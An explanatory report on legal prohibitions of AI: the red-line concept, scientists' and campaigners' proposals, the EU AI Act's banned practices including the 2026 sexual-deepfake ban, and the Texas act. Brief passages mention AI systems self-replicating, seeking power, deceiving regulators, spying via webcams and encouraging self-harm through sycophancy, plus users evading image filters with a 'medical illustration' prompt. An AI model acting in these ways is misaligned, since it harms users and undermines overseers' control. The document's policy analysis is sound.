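# AI red lines in existing law: what is banned, where, and with what force

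## What a legal red line for AI consists of

In AI policy, a red line is a rule that forbids a specific use of AI, ability of an AI system, or harmful result. Some red lines are already law. The European Union forbids a list of AI practices, several American states and cities have bans, and China restricts what generative systems may produce. Other red lines are only promises by governments and companies. No treaty written for AI sets such limits worldwide, although campaigners, scientists and United Nations officials have asked for one.

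A legal red line bans an activity outright, whereas most AI regulation allows activities on condition that somebody tests, documents or supervises them. For example, a rule that lets a bank score loan applicants with AI if it checks the scores for bias creates a duty to manage risk, while a rule that bans the bank from scoring applicants from their social-media posts is a red line. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of red lines to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable and call for prohibition rather than mitigation.

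Prohibitions can resemble risk management. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) catalogues civilian rules in nineteen countries and territories and the EU, excluding the United States and China. It found that prohibitions in Japan and Taiwan mostly prescribe steps that people must take to prevent a harm. Anyone who takes those steps has complied, even if the harm still happens.

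Campaigners often use the term more strictly. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 public appeal, reserve it for uses and behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Few enacted laws are that strict. About 90 percent of the 29 EU prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues recorded apply only under stated conditions. The term therefore has to cover rules with exceptions too, because it would otherwise leave out most of the EU's bans.

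### What a ban can aim at

A legal red line for AI can prohibit a use, a capability or an outcome. For example, software can now imitate a person's voice from a short recording. A legislature could forbid anyone to phone people in a cloned voice and ask for money. This would be a use prohibition, which bans applying AI to a given purpose, whatever the system can do. The legislature could instead forbid companies to release software that can clone a voice without the speaker's consent. This would be a capability prohibition, which bans a system from being able to do something, whatever its users want it for. Or it could penalise anyone who causes a person financial loss through a synthetic voice. This would be an outcome prohibition, which applies to a specified harmful result regardless of design or intent.

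Whether a red line bans a capability, a use or an outcome largely determines when enforcement can begin. A laboratory can test for a capability before release, but a banned use can be detected only after someone has engaged in it, and a banned outcome only after someone has been harmed. Schwab and colleagues therefore link capability bans to advance testing, use bans to the policing of conduct, and outcome bans to incident reports and liability. Of the 127 prohibitions in the survey, 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions.

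Much of the campaign literature instead divides red lines into unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviours. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by a group that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gives the example of an AI agent that spies through webcams to help with a legitimate request. The breach is the system's behaviour, since the person who made the request did nothing wrong. Strictly, a behaviour is what a system does and a capability is what it can do, but the organisers of the Global Call do not distinguish between them. Schwab and colleagues avoided the two-way split because legislatures overwhelmingly regulate the conduct of people and companies, so almost every enacted ban would have fallen into the same category.

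Capability bans matter most for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, because the many products companies build on such a model inherit the abilities it gains in training. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the state of the art. Laws often identify these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, while a 2025 California statute sets its threshold for frontier models ten times higher, at 10^26. Models above these thresholds face extra duties but are not banned. Training compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do.

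### Conditions and legal force

A ban can be absolute, with no exceptions, or conditional, applying only where stated conditions hold or safeguards are missing. "No shop may identify customers by their faces" is absolute, but adding "without their written consent" makes it conditional. A moratorium is a temporary halt. The freedom-of-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 (2024) advises campaigners that a moratorium can allow time for debate in places where calling for a full ban would end discussion.

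Absolute bans often have the least provision for enforcement. In the survey by Schwab and colleagues, 27 of 39 absolute prohibitions name no mechanism for detecting breaches. According to the survey, this is because absolute bans tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to reputation, while conditional bans more often belong to administrative regimes that already have a supervisor. The count covers only what the texts specify, and police may well catch offenders under a statute that names no detection method.

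A rule can be strictly worded without being legally binding. Binding law creates duties that an authority or a court can enforce, while soft law, such as guidelines, declarations and pledges, does not. For example, the ethics principles of the United Arab Emirates categorically rule out AI systems that autonomously hurt or deceive humans, but they are advisory. Soft law can still influence behavior in practice. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that recipients of ministry guidance in Japan take it to mean "obey". A state that has signed a treaty is a signatory. If it has also ratified the treaty, it is a party and is bound once the treaty is in force.

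Many laws forbid misuses of AI without mentioning AI. These technology-neutral laws forbid an act whatever tool the offender uses, so using a cloned voice to defraud someone is still fraud. A country with no AI statute may therefore still have red lines that apply to AI.

### The six parts of a working ban

Whether a ban works depends on what it forbids, whom it addresses, where it applies, whom it exempts, who detects breaches and what consequences a breach has. Suppose a city council bars landlords in the city from using facial recognition to decide who enters an apartment building.

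The council's rule forbids facial recognition, so a landlord could legally install a system that recognises tenants by their walk. If the rule had banned "intrusive identification technology" instead, it would be unclear whether a fingerprint lock counted. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, published on the OECD's AI policy site as a companion to the Global Call, proposes a middle way between narrow and vague wording. Policymakers set one boundary where conduct is clearly acceptable and another where it is clearly unacceptable, then work through cases until little grey area remains. The article says this is easier for a system that copies itself, which is an identifiable act, than for one that seeks power.

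Advice on weapons of mass destruction is another hard case because, as the World Economic Forum group points out, what counts as effective advice depends on what the user intends and already knows. However, one participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argued that the more concrete a red line becomes, the looser its connection to the abstract danger behind it. The landlord with the walk-recognition system is a small example of this.

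The council's rule applies to landlords. In AI law, a landlord is a deployer, someone who uses an AI system in their own activity. The camera company is the provider, which develops a system, or has another firm develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider can keep selling, and a landlord can hire a security firm to run the doors because the firm is not a landlord. American cities have faced this problem when banning facial recognition in their own departments. ARTICLE 19 found that some of their ordinances cover only direct acquisition or use. Boston's also bars the city from arranging for a third party to run such a system on its behalf, and Portland, Oregon's covers donated equipment.

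The rule applies only within the city limits, so the same landlord may keep the cameras running in the next town. Some laws have extraterritorial reach, meaning they apply to people or companies outside the jurisdiction that made them, but city ordinances rarely do. ARTICLE 19 also warns that when a local ban makes one supplier withdraw, a competitor from a place without a ban may take over its customers.

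Now suppose that the council adds "except where necessary for public safety". Any landlord can claim that the cameras are there for safety, so the exception covers most of what the rule was meant to stop. According to ARTICLE 19, how much damage an exemption does depends on who decides that it applies, how much discretion they have and what safeguards follow. An exception that required a judge's order for each building would leave most of the ban intact. *Open letter AI and fundamental rights* (2021), from the digital-rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi), objected that the broad exceptions in the draft of the EU's AI law undermined "the very principle of a prohibition".

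Breaches are hard to detect in this case because tenants can see a camera but cannot tell whether its software matches faces. The council has not assigned anyone to check, so a breach comes to light only if an employee reports it or a journalist investigates. Requiring every entry system to be registered with the housing office and inspected would provide a way to detect breaches.

The last part of a red line is the consequence for crossing it. If the fine is fifty dollars a year, a large landlord will pay it as a running cost. If the council passed the rule as a statement of principle, there is no fine. Even a heavy penalty does little if nobody inspects the doors. For some harms, punishment of any size comes too late. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that fines and even criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible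 loss of human control, so developers should have to prove in advance that their systems will stay within the line. The paper concedes that the developers of many current language models probably could not do so. It argues that the required level of safety should depend on what people need for their protection, and that developers who cannot meet it must redesign their systems. A participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* had the opposite worry, that lines drawn too early could handicap beneficial development.

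### Where the phrase comes from

The term "red line" was in dispute in Brussels before the EU had any AI law. In 2018 and 2019, a group of 52 experts drafted ethics guidelines for the European Commission. Two of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and the Zalando developer Urs Bergmann, had the task of defining things that Europe should never do with AI. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens and the automated identification of people by their faces. Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that industry representatives pushed to have the term deleted. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text, which was not binding. A slide from that March by Metzinger (2019) reads "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more." Klöver and Fanta rely heavily on members who were unhappy with the result, and the head of the industry association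 Digitaleurope, whom one member blamed for the deletion, declined to comment.

Civil-society groups then turned the phrase into a demand for legislation. In January 2021 EDRi and 61 other organisations sent the Commission a letter, *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines*, asking for an explicit ban on indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public places. They also asked for legal restrictions or red lines on AI at borders, in predictive policing, in access to welfare and in criminal-justice risk assessment. All of these demands concern uses of AI, mostly by the state.

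Scientists gave the phrase a different content. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading researchers from China and Western countries, produced a statement in Beijing, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its five red lines concern the systems themselves:

- No AI system should be able to make copies of itself, or make itself more capable, unless humans explicitly approve and help.
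- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other four lines.

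The scientists placed the burden of proof on developers. They also asked governments to register models and training runs above set thresholds of compute or capability, and to allow access to global markets only where domestic rules meet a common standard.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines combined the two strands. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reported that more than 200 prominent people had signed at the launch. By July 2026 the organisers counted over 300, along with more than 90 organisations. The signatories asked governments to reach an international political agreement on clear and verifiable red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. In late November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking states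 to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives examples of red lines but does not endorse a particular list. The forbidden uses include handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, mass surveillance, and systems that pass themselves off as human. The forbidden behaviours include self-replication without human authorisation and help with weapons of mass destruction. The organisers want any future treaty to contain a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee it. National governments would write the prohibitions into domestic law, license advanced systems and punish violations, while an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could check compliance.

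The organisers see existing rules as something to build on. The companion article, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, is more critical. It describes the rules as mainly national or regional, often voluntary, and not always backed by clear definitions and robust enforcement, and adds that few fully anticipate the risks of the most advanced systems. The first precedent it lists is the European Union's AI Act.

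## The European Union's list of banned AI practices

The AI Act is a European Union regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its provisions set conditions for AI systems that remain legal. The outright bans are all in Article 5, which listed eight practices when it began to apply on 2 February 2025. An amendment added two more bans, both on sexual material, which apply from 2 December 2026.

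Seven of the original eight bans cover placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service and using it, so they bind providers as well as deployers. The ban on live facial recognition by police covers only use, so a company may still sell the equipment. The Act does not apply to systems built or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, to research before a product reaches the market, or to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. It does apply to foreign providers that sell into the EU.

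Almost every ban has several conditions, and a practice that fails to meet any one of them is outside the ban, though other law may still forbid it. In February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines that work through the conditions with examples. The guidelines are soft law, and the Commission notes in *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the bans authoritatively. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, tells companies in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment.

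### Manipulation and exploitation

The ban on manipulation requires a technique, a distortion of behaviour and a harm, each leading to the next:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The technique aims to distort someone's behaviour materially, or has that effect. It must appreciably weaken the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision that the person would not otherwise have made.
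3. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose an investment app's chatbot poses as a human adviser. It tells a customer that an offer closes in ten minutes, although there is no deadline, and she hurries to move her savings into a worthless token. This meets all the conditions of the ban, because the false identity and false deadline are deceptive techniques, they keep her from making an informed decision, she would not have bought the token otherwise, and she loses her savings.

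Changing any one of these facts can take the app outside the ban. If the chatbot had described a risky product truthfully, there would be no deceptive technique. If the customer had already made up her mind to buy, the lie would not have changed her decision. If she had lost only five euros, the harm would hardly be significant. In that last case, the invented deadline would still break EU consumer law, but the AI Act would not ban it.

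The ban can apply even if nobody intended the harm, according to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. The Commission's guidelines count physical, psychological and financial harm, including small harms that build up over time. The recitals exempt ordinary advertising that complies with the law, and psychological treatment that follows medical standards. The ban is hard to apply to an app that merely coaxes people into scrolling for longer, because an authority would have to show both that the design impaired their judgement and that the harm went beyond a few lost hours.

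A separate ban covers AI systems that exploit a vulnerability arising from a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, even if they use no hidden or deceptive technique. It applies only if the system's purpose or effect is to materially distort behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. One of the Commission's examples is an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor districts who are in severe financial difficulty. A lender may still advertise fair loans to the same people, and a toy maker may use AI to teach children.

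The ban covers only the vulnerabilities it lists. The Commission does not count loneliness as a specific social situation, because anyone can be lonely. A companion chatbot that exploits a user's loneliness to sell upgrades would break this ban only if it also exploited a listed vulnerability, such as the user's age. Otherwise an authority would have to use the manipulation ban and also prove that the chatbot used a technique covered by that ban.

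### Social scoring and crime prediction

The ban on social scoring applies to companies as well as public authorities, though the Commission's original 2021 proposal covered only public authorities. It covers systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or their personal characteristics, whether known or predicted. The score must also lead to worse treatment that meets at least one of two conditions: it occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or it is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

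In the Commission's view, a welfare office would meet these conditions if it estimated the risk of fraud from claimants' social-media activity or a spouse's nationality, and so would an insurer that set life-insurance premiums using irrelevant spending data from a bank. Ordinary credit scoring remains lawful because a lender that checks income and outgoings to decide whether a borrower can repay is using relevant data for a related purpose. A car insurer may also charge a reckless driver more based on data from a device in the car, as long as the increase is proportionate to the risk. The test depends on where the data came from and how severe the consequence is, so the existence of a score is not enough to meet it.

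The ban on crime prediction covers systems that assess a person's risk of committing an offence based "solely" on profiling or on their personality traits and characteristics. Examples of these characteristics in the recitals include nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car. A police force could not use software that ranks residents as likely burglars using only their age, address and debts.

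Detectives who already have a suspect's fingerprints from a broken window may use AI to help assess that person's involvement, because the human assessment starts from objective and verifiable facts linked to a crime. Software that looks for suspicious payments is also lawful because it examines transactions, and software that forecasts which streets will see burglaries is lawful in principle because it assesses places. The civil-society groups that wrote to the Commission in 2021 had asked for limits on predictive policing generally, but the enacted text bans only one method, predicting a person's offending solely from profiling. A police force that adds a relevant fact to a profile can argue that its assessment no longer depends solely on profiling, and a court would have to decide how much weight the fact actually carried.

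### Faces, emotions and biometric categories

The ban on face scraping is the simplest on the list. It prohibits AI systems that create or expand facial-recognition databases through untargeted collection of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. It requires no proof of harm and has no exception for police. Its only conditions are how the images are collected, where they come from and what the database is for. The Commission therefore considers the ban not to cover collecting voice recordings, or collecting faces to train a model that generates images of imaginary people. Searching for pictures of one named person is targeted, so it is also outside the ban. EU data-protection law still applies to all three practices.

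Emotion recognition is illegal only in workplaces and educational institutions. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a call centre, which breaks the ban if it uses webcams and voice analysis to track whether its employees are angry, but not if it uses voice analysis to track whether its customers are angry, for instance to help staff cope with a difficult call. This holds even if the software is identical. The recitals justify the ban partly by the imbalance of power at work and in education.

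The customers still have some protection. The centre has to tell them that the system is running. The Act also classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties such as testing and documentation, but the 2026 amendment postponed those duties until 2 December 2027.

Even at work, the Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour such as a face, voice or way of walking. The ban therefore does not cover an employer who uses software to look for unhappiness in the wording of staff emails. It also does not cover detecting tiredness in a lorry driver, because the recitals treat fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions. There is an exception for medical and safety reasons, but the Commission reads it narrowly, so a firm could not use it to justify general monitoring of stress among its staff.

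The ban on biometric categorisation covers systems that sort individual people by their biometric data to deduce one of the following:

- sexual orientation or sex life
- beliefs about religion or philosophy
- race
- political views
- membership of a trade union

A platform that guessed users' politics from their photographs to send them campaign messages would break this ban. Sorting people by age, eye colour or hair colour would not, because the ban does not list those traits. The ban also does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, for example to check that a medical dataset contains enough people with dark skin. Categorising biometric data in law enforcement is also exempt. The Act's definition of biometric categorisation excludes categorisation that is a minor and technically necessary part of another commercial service, such as a filter that shows shoppers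 how glasses would look on their face.

### Live identification by police

The last of the original bans is on using real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. "Remote" means the system identifies people at a distance without their active involvement, usually by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. "Real-time" includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes before running the software.

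Police may nevertheless use such a system where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable
- to locate or identify someone suspected of one of the serious offences listed in an annex to the Act, if the national maximum sentence for it is at least four years

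The annex includes murder, rape, drug trafficking, armed robbery and environmental crime. The AI Act does not itself give any police force the power to use live facial recognition, even for a listed purpose. Each member state decides whether to permit it for all, some or none of these purposes, and must pass detailed national rules if it does. The ban applies in full in any state without such a law, and states may also adopt stricter rules than the Act's.

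Suppose police believe a murder suspect will attend a football match, in a country that has passed such a law. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. They must then ask a judge, or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding, to authorise this use, with limits on the time, the place and the people sought. In an urgent case they may start using the system first, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are seeking, and they may not take a decision that harms someone legally based only on the system's output. They must also notify the market-surveillance and data-protection authorities of each use.

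These conditions leave police much less discretion than a bare exception for public safety would. But to find one suspect, the software still has to scan the face of every spectator who passes the camera.

The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage, although these can reveal just as much about where a person has been. The Act regulates them as high-risk, with duties that again start in December 2027. The ban also excludes systems that only verify identity, such as a gate that compares a traveller with her passport photograph. A supermarket that runs live facial recognition for its own security is not engaged in law enforcement, so it falls under data-protection law instead.

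### Intimate images and child sexual abuse material

None of the original bans mentioned software that undresses people in photographs. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports that such services require only an email address and an ordinary portrait, and that the first few images are free. The problem became politically urgent when users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of people, some of them minors (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026).

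Legislators added the ban to an existing bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was meant to simplify the AI Act and postpone parts of it. Member states included the ban in their negotiating position at the last minute in March, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the bill (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position*). The European Parliament approved the bill in June by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect with fines up to €35M*). The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), inserted points (ba) and (bb) into the list of prohibited practices.

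Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity. It applies when the person has not explicitly consented to the material's creation. Consent must be freely given, specific and informed, so agreeing to pose for a photograph is not consent to an altered version.

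"Realistic" refers only to how the person is depicted, so a lifelike nude of a politician on the moon would qualify. The ban does not cover crude cartoons, pictures of people who do not exist, or partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. It also does not cover edits to an existing intimate photograph, as long as they do not increase the exposure or change the sexual activity shown. Brightening the photograph is therefore lawful under this provision, but removing a remaining item of clothing may not be.

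Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive. Consent is irrelevant. The material need not show an identifiable child, and under the recitals it includes wholly synthetic images. The only exception is for people who have a "without right" defence in national law, which covers conduct that would be criminal without legal authority. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, a network of hotlines that take reports of such material, gives certain criminal investigations and the authorised testing of AI systems as examples. Without the exception, a company could break the law by testing whether its filters work.

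### When a general image generator breaks the ban

Almost any powerful image generator could produce a nude picture of a real person if its developer did nothing to prevent it. A ban on every system with this capability would have covered most of the industry, and the recitals state that providers may keep developing it. The amendment therefore sets a test for both new points, under which a provider breaks the ban in either of two situations.

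One is that the prohibited output is the system's intended purpose. The other has two parts. The system's design, training or features must make the output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. It must also lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or learns about from reports. The following invented cases show how the test works for images of adults.

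| System | What decides the case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An app sold for undressing people in photographs, which never checks consent | The prohibited output is its purpose | Banned |
| A general image generator with no filters, which returns a nude version of a portrait whenever a user asks | The output is foreseeable and reproducible, and safeguards are missing | Banned |
| The same generator with up-to-date filters, whose provider closes gaps as users report them | The safeguards are reasonable and adequate | Lawful |
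| A generator that can produce such images only after someone has retrained it extensively | The output requires significant technical modification | Lawful for the original provider |

An app designed to make explicit images can still be lawful if the people in them consent. For example, an adult performer might use one to produce pictures of herself. Under the recitals, the provider should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. A checkbox where the user declares that everyone has agreed would be hard to defend as reliable.

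For a general-purpose generator, most disputes will probably be about the safeguards. The recitals list measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. These are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The article is stricter, because it requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output. A provider could therefore cite the recital to defend a filter that stops 99 out of 100 attempts, even if an authority cites the article against it. The standard will also rise over time, because filters that are state of the art in 2026 may not be in 2028.

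Safeguards must also withstand foreseeable tricks. If users can get past a filter by asking for a "medical illustration" of a named colleague, the provider cannot treat the users as solely responsible. It must deal with the trick once it knows about it, and perhaps before.

It is harder to tell how the ban applies to models with downloadable weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model on their own computer without the developer seeing. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a post on a Swedish digital-rights blog, points out that the Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not extend to prohibited practices. He concludes that someone who adapts an open model to undress people becomes a provider and can break the ban. He finds it less clear whether the same is true of someone who only shares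 a general model's weights, because weights by themselves are not a finished system. According to the recitals, what counts as reasonable corrective action depends on how the provider released the system, including whether the release was open-source.

The test is different for users: a deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Someone who designs birthday cards with an unfiltered generator does not break the ban, nor does someone who gets an explicit image by accident. A deployer who gets around a generator's strong safeguards to make such an image does break it, even though the provider may have complied.

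Alexandersson takes the ban to cover private individuals as well. The wording leaves room for doubt, since the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who uses an app at home to undress a classmate in a photograph might therefore be outside the AI Act, while the company behind the app is not. Criminal law may still apply to the teenager, and the recitals state that the new bans do not prevent prosecution.

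The European Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans on the day the bans began to apply, and the public can comment until 8 January 2027. In *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, the Commission says the draft explains how the bans apply and will stand alongside the 2025 guidelines. Like those guidelines, the final version will not bind the courts. Providers must comply in the meantime, and their only settled guide is the article and its recitals.

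### Whether the conditions hollow out the bans

Critics have long argued that the list's conditions allow too much, as EDRi did of the draft in 2021. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), an academic chapter, divides the final bans into absolute and relative ones and counts the provision's limited scope among its shortcomings. Much in the text supports this complaint. The ban on employers reading workers' emotions covers their faces but not their emails, and the ban on police scanning a crowd live without authorisation does not cover searching the recording the next day.

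The argument for precise prohibitions is that nobody can apply a vague one. A company that risks a fine of 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover needs to know what is banned, and so does the authority imposing the fine. Organisations that responded to the Commission's consultation on the 2025 guidelines asked for clearer boundaries around emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and social scoring. Supporters of a ban can also want precision. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the plan to prohibit sexual deepfakes but insisted on a careful design that would spare legitimate uses. In the recitals, the EU defends the new bans as "closely tailored", since they restrict freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business.

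This reply works well for some conditions and badly for others. The ban on face scraping is narrow and clear, and an inspector who can see how a company built its database can apply it. The emotion-recognition ban is limited to work and education, which is also clear, but a ban everywhere would have been just as precise and would have protected the call centre's customers too. The legislators' choice to protect fewer people therefore needs a separate justification.

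The conditions in the manipulation ban narrow the rule without making it much more precise. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about when a technique "appreciably" impairs a decision or when harm becomes significant, and an authority has to prove both, along with the causal links between them. Some threshold is necessary, because otherwise the ban might cover any misleading advertisement that an AI system helped to write. But the ban will be easiest to apply to frauds that were already illegal. The word "solely" in the crime-prediction ban has a similar weakness, since a police force can change its legal position by adding a fact to the file.

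Conditions are easier to justify in the sexual-deepfake ban. Its test of foreseeable output and missing safeguards lets the ban cover a general image generator whose provider has neglected the problem. Without that test, legislators would have had to choose between banning general image generators and banning only the apps that openly advertise nudification. Like many of the prohibitions in Japan and Taiwan, the ban works by requiring precautions, so its effect will depend heavily on how strictly authorities judge them.

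A precise list also takes time to update. The original text did not name nudification, so the EU had to pass an amendment to prohibit it explicitly. That was quick for EU legislation, but the ban began to apply only in December 2026, many months after the outcry over Grok. The Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list needs changing, but any addition has to go through Parliament and the member states.

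## Bans in national and state law outside the European Union

Texas, Kazakhstan, Peru and Vietnam each have a general AI law that, like the EU's AI Act, lists forbidden practices. All four took effect between 1 January and 1 March 2026. Their lists partly overlap with the EU's but differ in whom they bind and what an authority must prove. The penalties differ even more. A Texas court can impose $200,000 for a single violation, while Peru's regulation contains no fine. Other legislatures have banned individual uses of AI or added new offences to criminal law.

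### The Texas act

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which the governor signed in June 2025, contains six bans. Four of them apply to any person or company:

- Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes.
- Nobody may develop or deploy a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a group that civil-rights law protects, such as people of one race, sex or age.
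- Nobody may develop or deploy a system with the sole intent of impairing someone's rights under the US Constitution.
- Nobody may develop or distribute a system with the sole intent of producing or distributing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes. The same section bans intentionally developing or distributing a chatbot that describes sexual conduct while posing as a child.

The other two bind only government bodies:

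- They may not use AI to give people a social score if the score may lead to disproportionate treatment, to worse treatment in an unrelated context, or to a breach of legal rights.
- They may not use AI to identify a specific person from biometric data, or by gathering images from the internet, without that person's consent. This ban applies only if the gathering would infringe a right that the person already has.

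A private company in Texas may therefore score its customers' social behaviour, which the EU forbids if the score leads to unfair treatment. Public universities may too, because the act does not count them as government bodies.

The biometric ban is weaker than it appears because the act's definition of biometric data leaves out photographs, video and any data that software generates from them. Most facial recognition relies on this material. A police force that matched faces from camera footage would probably break the ban only if it had also gathered images unlawfully, in which case it would already have broken another law.

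Another part of the act tightens an older Texas law on companies that capture fingerprints, voiceprints or face measurements. A company can no longer treat a picture on the internet as proof of consent unless the person pictured made it public. But the act also exempts companies that use such data to train AI models, as long as nobody uses the system to identify specific people.

Most of the Texas bans depend on the developer's or deployer's intent, and "sole intent" is especially hard to prove. A company that sells an app that undresses people in photographs, but also advertises it for designing swimwear, can argue that it had two purposes. In the EU, the second purpose would not exempt the app if nude images were a foreseeable result and the safeguards were inadequate.

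Only the state's attorney general can sue under the act, and victims have no right to bring their own case. The procedure gives companies several chances to avoid a penalty:

1. A consumer complains through the attorney general's website. The attorney general can then demand information from the company, including a general description of the system's purpose, training data, outputs and safeguards.
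2. If the attorney general concludes that the company has broken the act, he must send a written notice and wait 60 days.
3. If the company fixes the problem within those 60 days, documents how it did so and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat, the attorney general cannot sue.
4. Otherwise he can ask a court for an order to stop and for a civil penalty. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it considers incurable. A continuing violation costs a further $2,000 to $40,000 a day.

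The act does not specify which violations can be cured. A company that ran a forbidden system for a year and withdrew it on receiving the notice could argue that it had cured the violation and owed nothing, though this would be harder to argue if someone had died as a result.

A court presumes that the company used reasonable care unless the evidence shows otherwise. The company is not liable if somebody else misused its system, or if it discovered the violation itself through testing or feedback. The same applies to a violation it discovered through an internal review, if it substantially follows a recognised risk-management framework such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. These defences reward companies for looking for problems. They also let a company escape liability for a violation that it found but had not yet corrected, because the act does not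 expressly require a correction.

Five of the six bans cover development, but the attorney general cannot collect a penalty for a system that nobody has deployed. He could still ask a court to stop the development. Agencies that license professionals can add their own sanctions, up to $100,000 or the loss of a licence, but only after a violation is found and the attorney general recommends them.

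The act also overrides every city and county rule on the use of AI in Texas, so cities there cannot adopt facial recognition bans like those in Boston and Portland, Oregon.

### Intent and effect

A ban based on intent can give the opposite result from one based on effect. For example, a property company in Dallas might use AI to reject any applicant who has ever faced an eviction case, because the company wants tenants who pay on time. Suppose the software turns down 40 of every 100 Black applicants and 15 of every 100 white applicants.

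The company has not broken the Texas act, because it did not intend to discriminate. Under the act, a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, does not prove intent by itself. But the company could be liable under the federal Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that this law covers practices with a discriminatory effect, and the National Law Review says this includes tenant screening by AI. The company would have to show a legitimate need for the eviction rule, and it could still lose if a less harmful rule would have met that need.

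If the company's owner orders the software to mark down Black applicants, but the setting does not work and the software rejects both groups at the same rate, the company has still deployed a system with an intent that the Texas act forbids. There would be nothing to punish under a test of effect.

Supporters of an intent test can argue that it is fairer to people who meant no harm and spares small companies from searching for every disparity in their results. Its weakness is that harm from AI is often unintended. Developers do not choose everything a model learns, and investigators will rarely find a written admission of a forbidden aim. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager because its training rewarded agreeing with users, the Texas ban on encouraging self-harm does not apply, since nobody intended that result. The EU's ban on manipulation can apply without intent to harm, but it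 requires a manipulative or deceptive technique.

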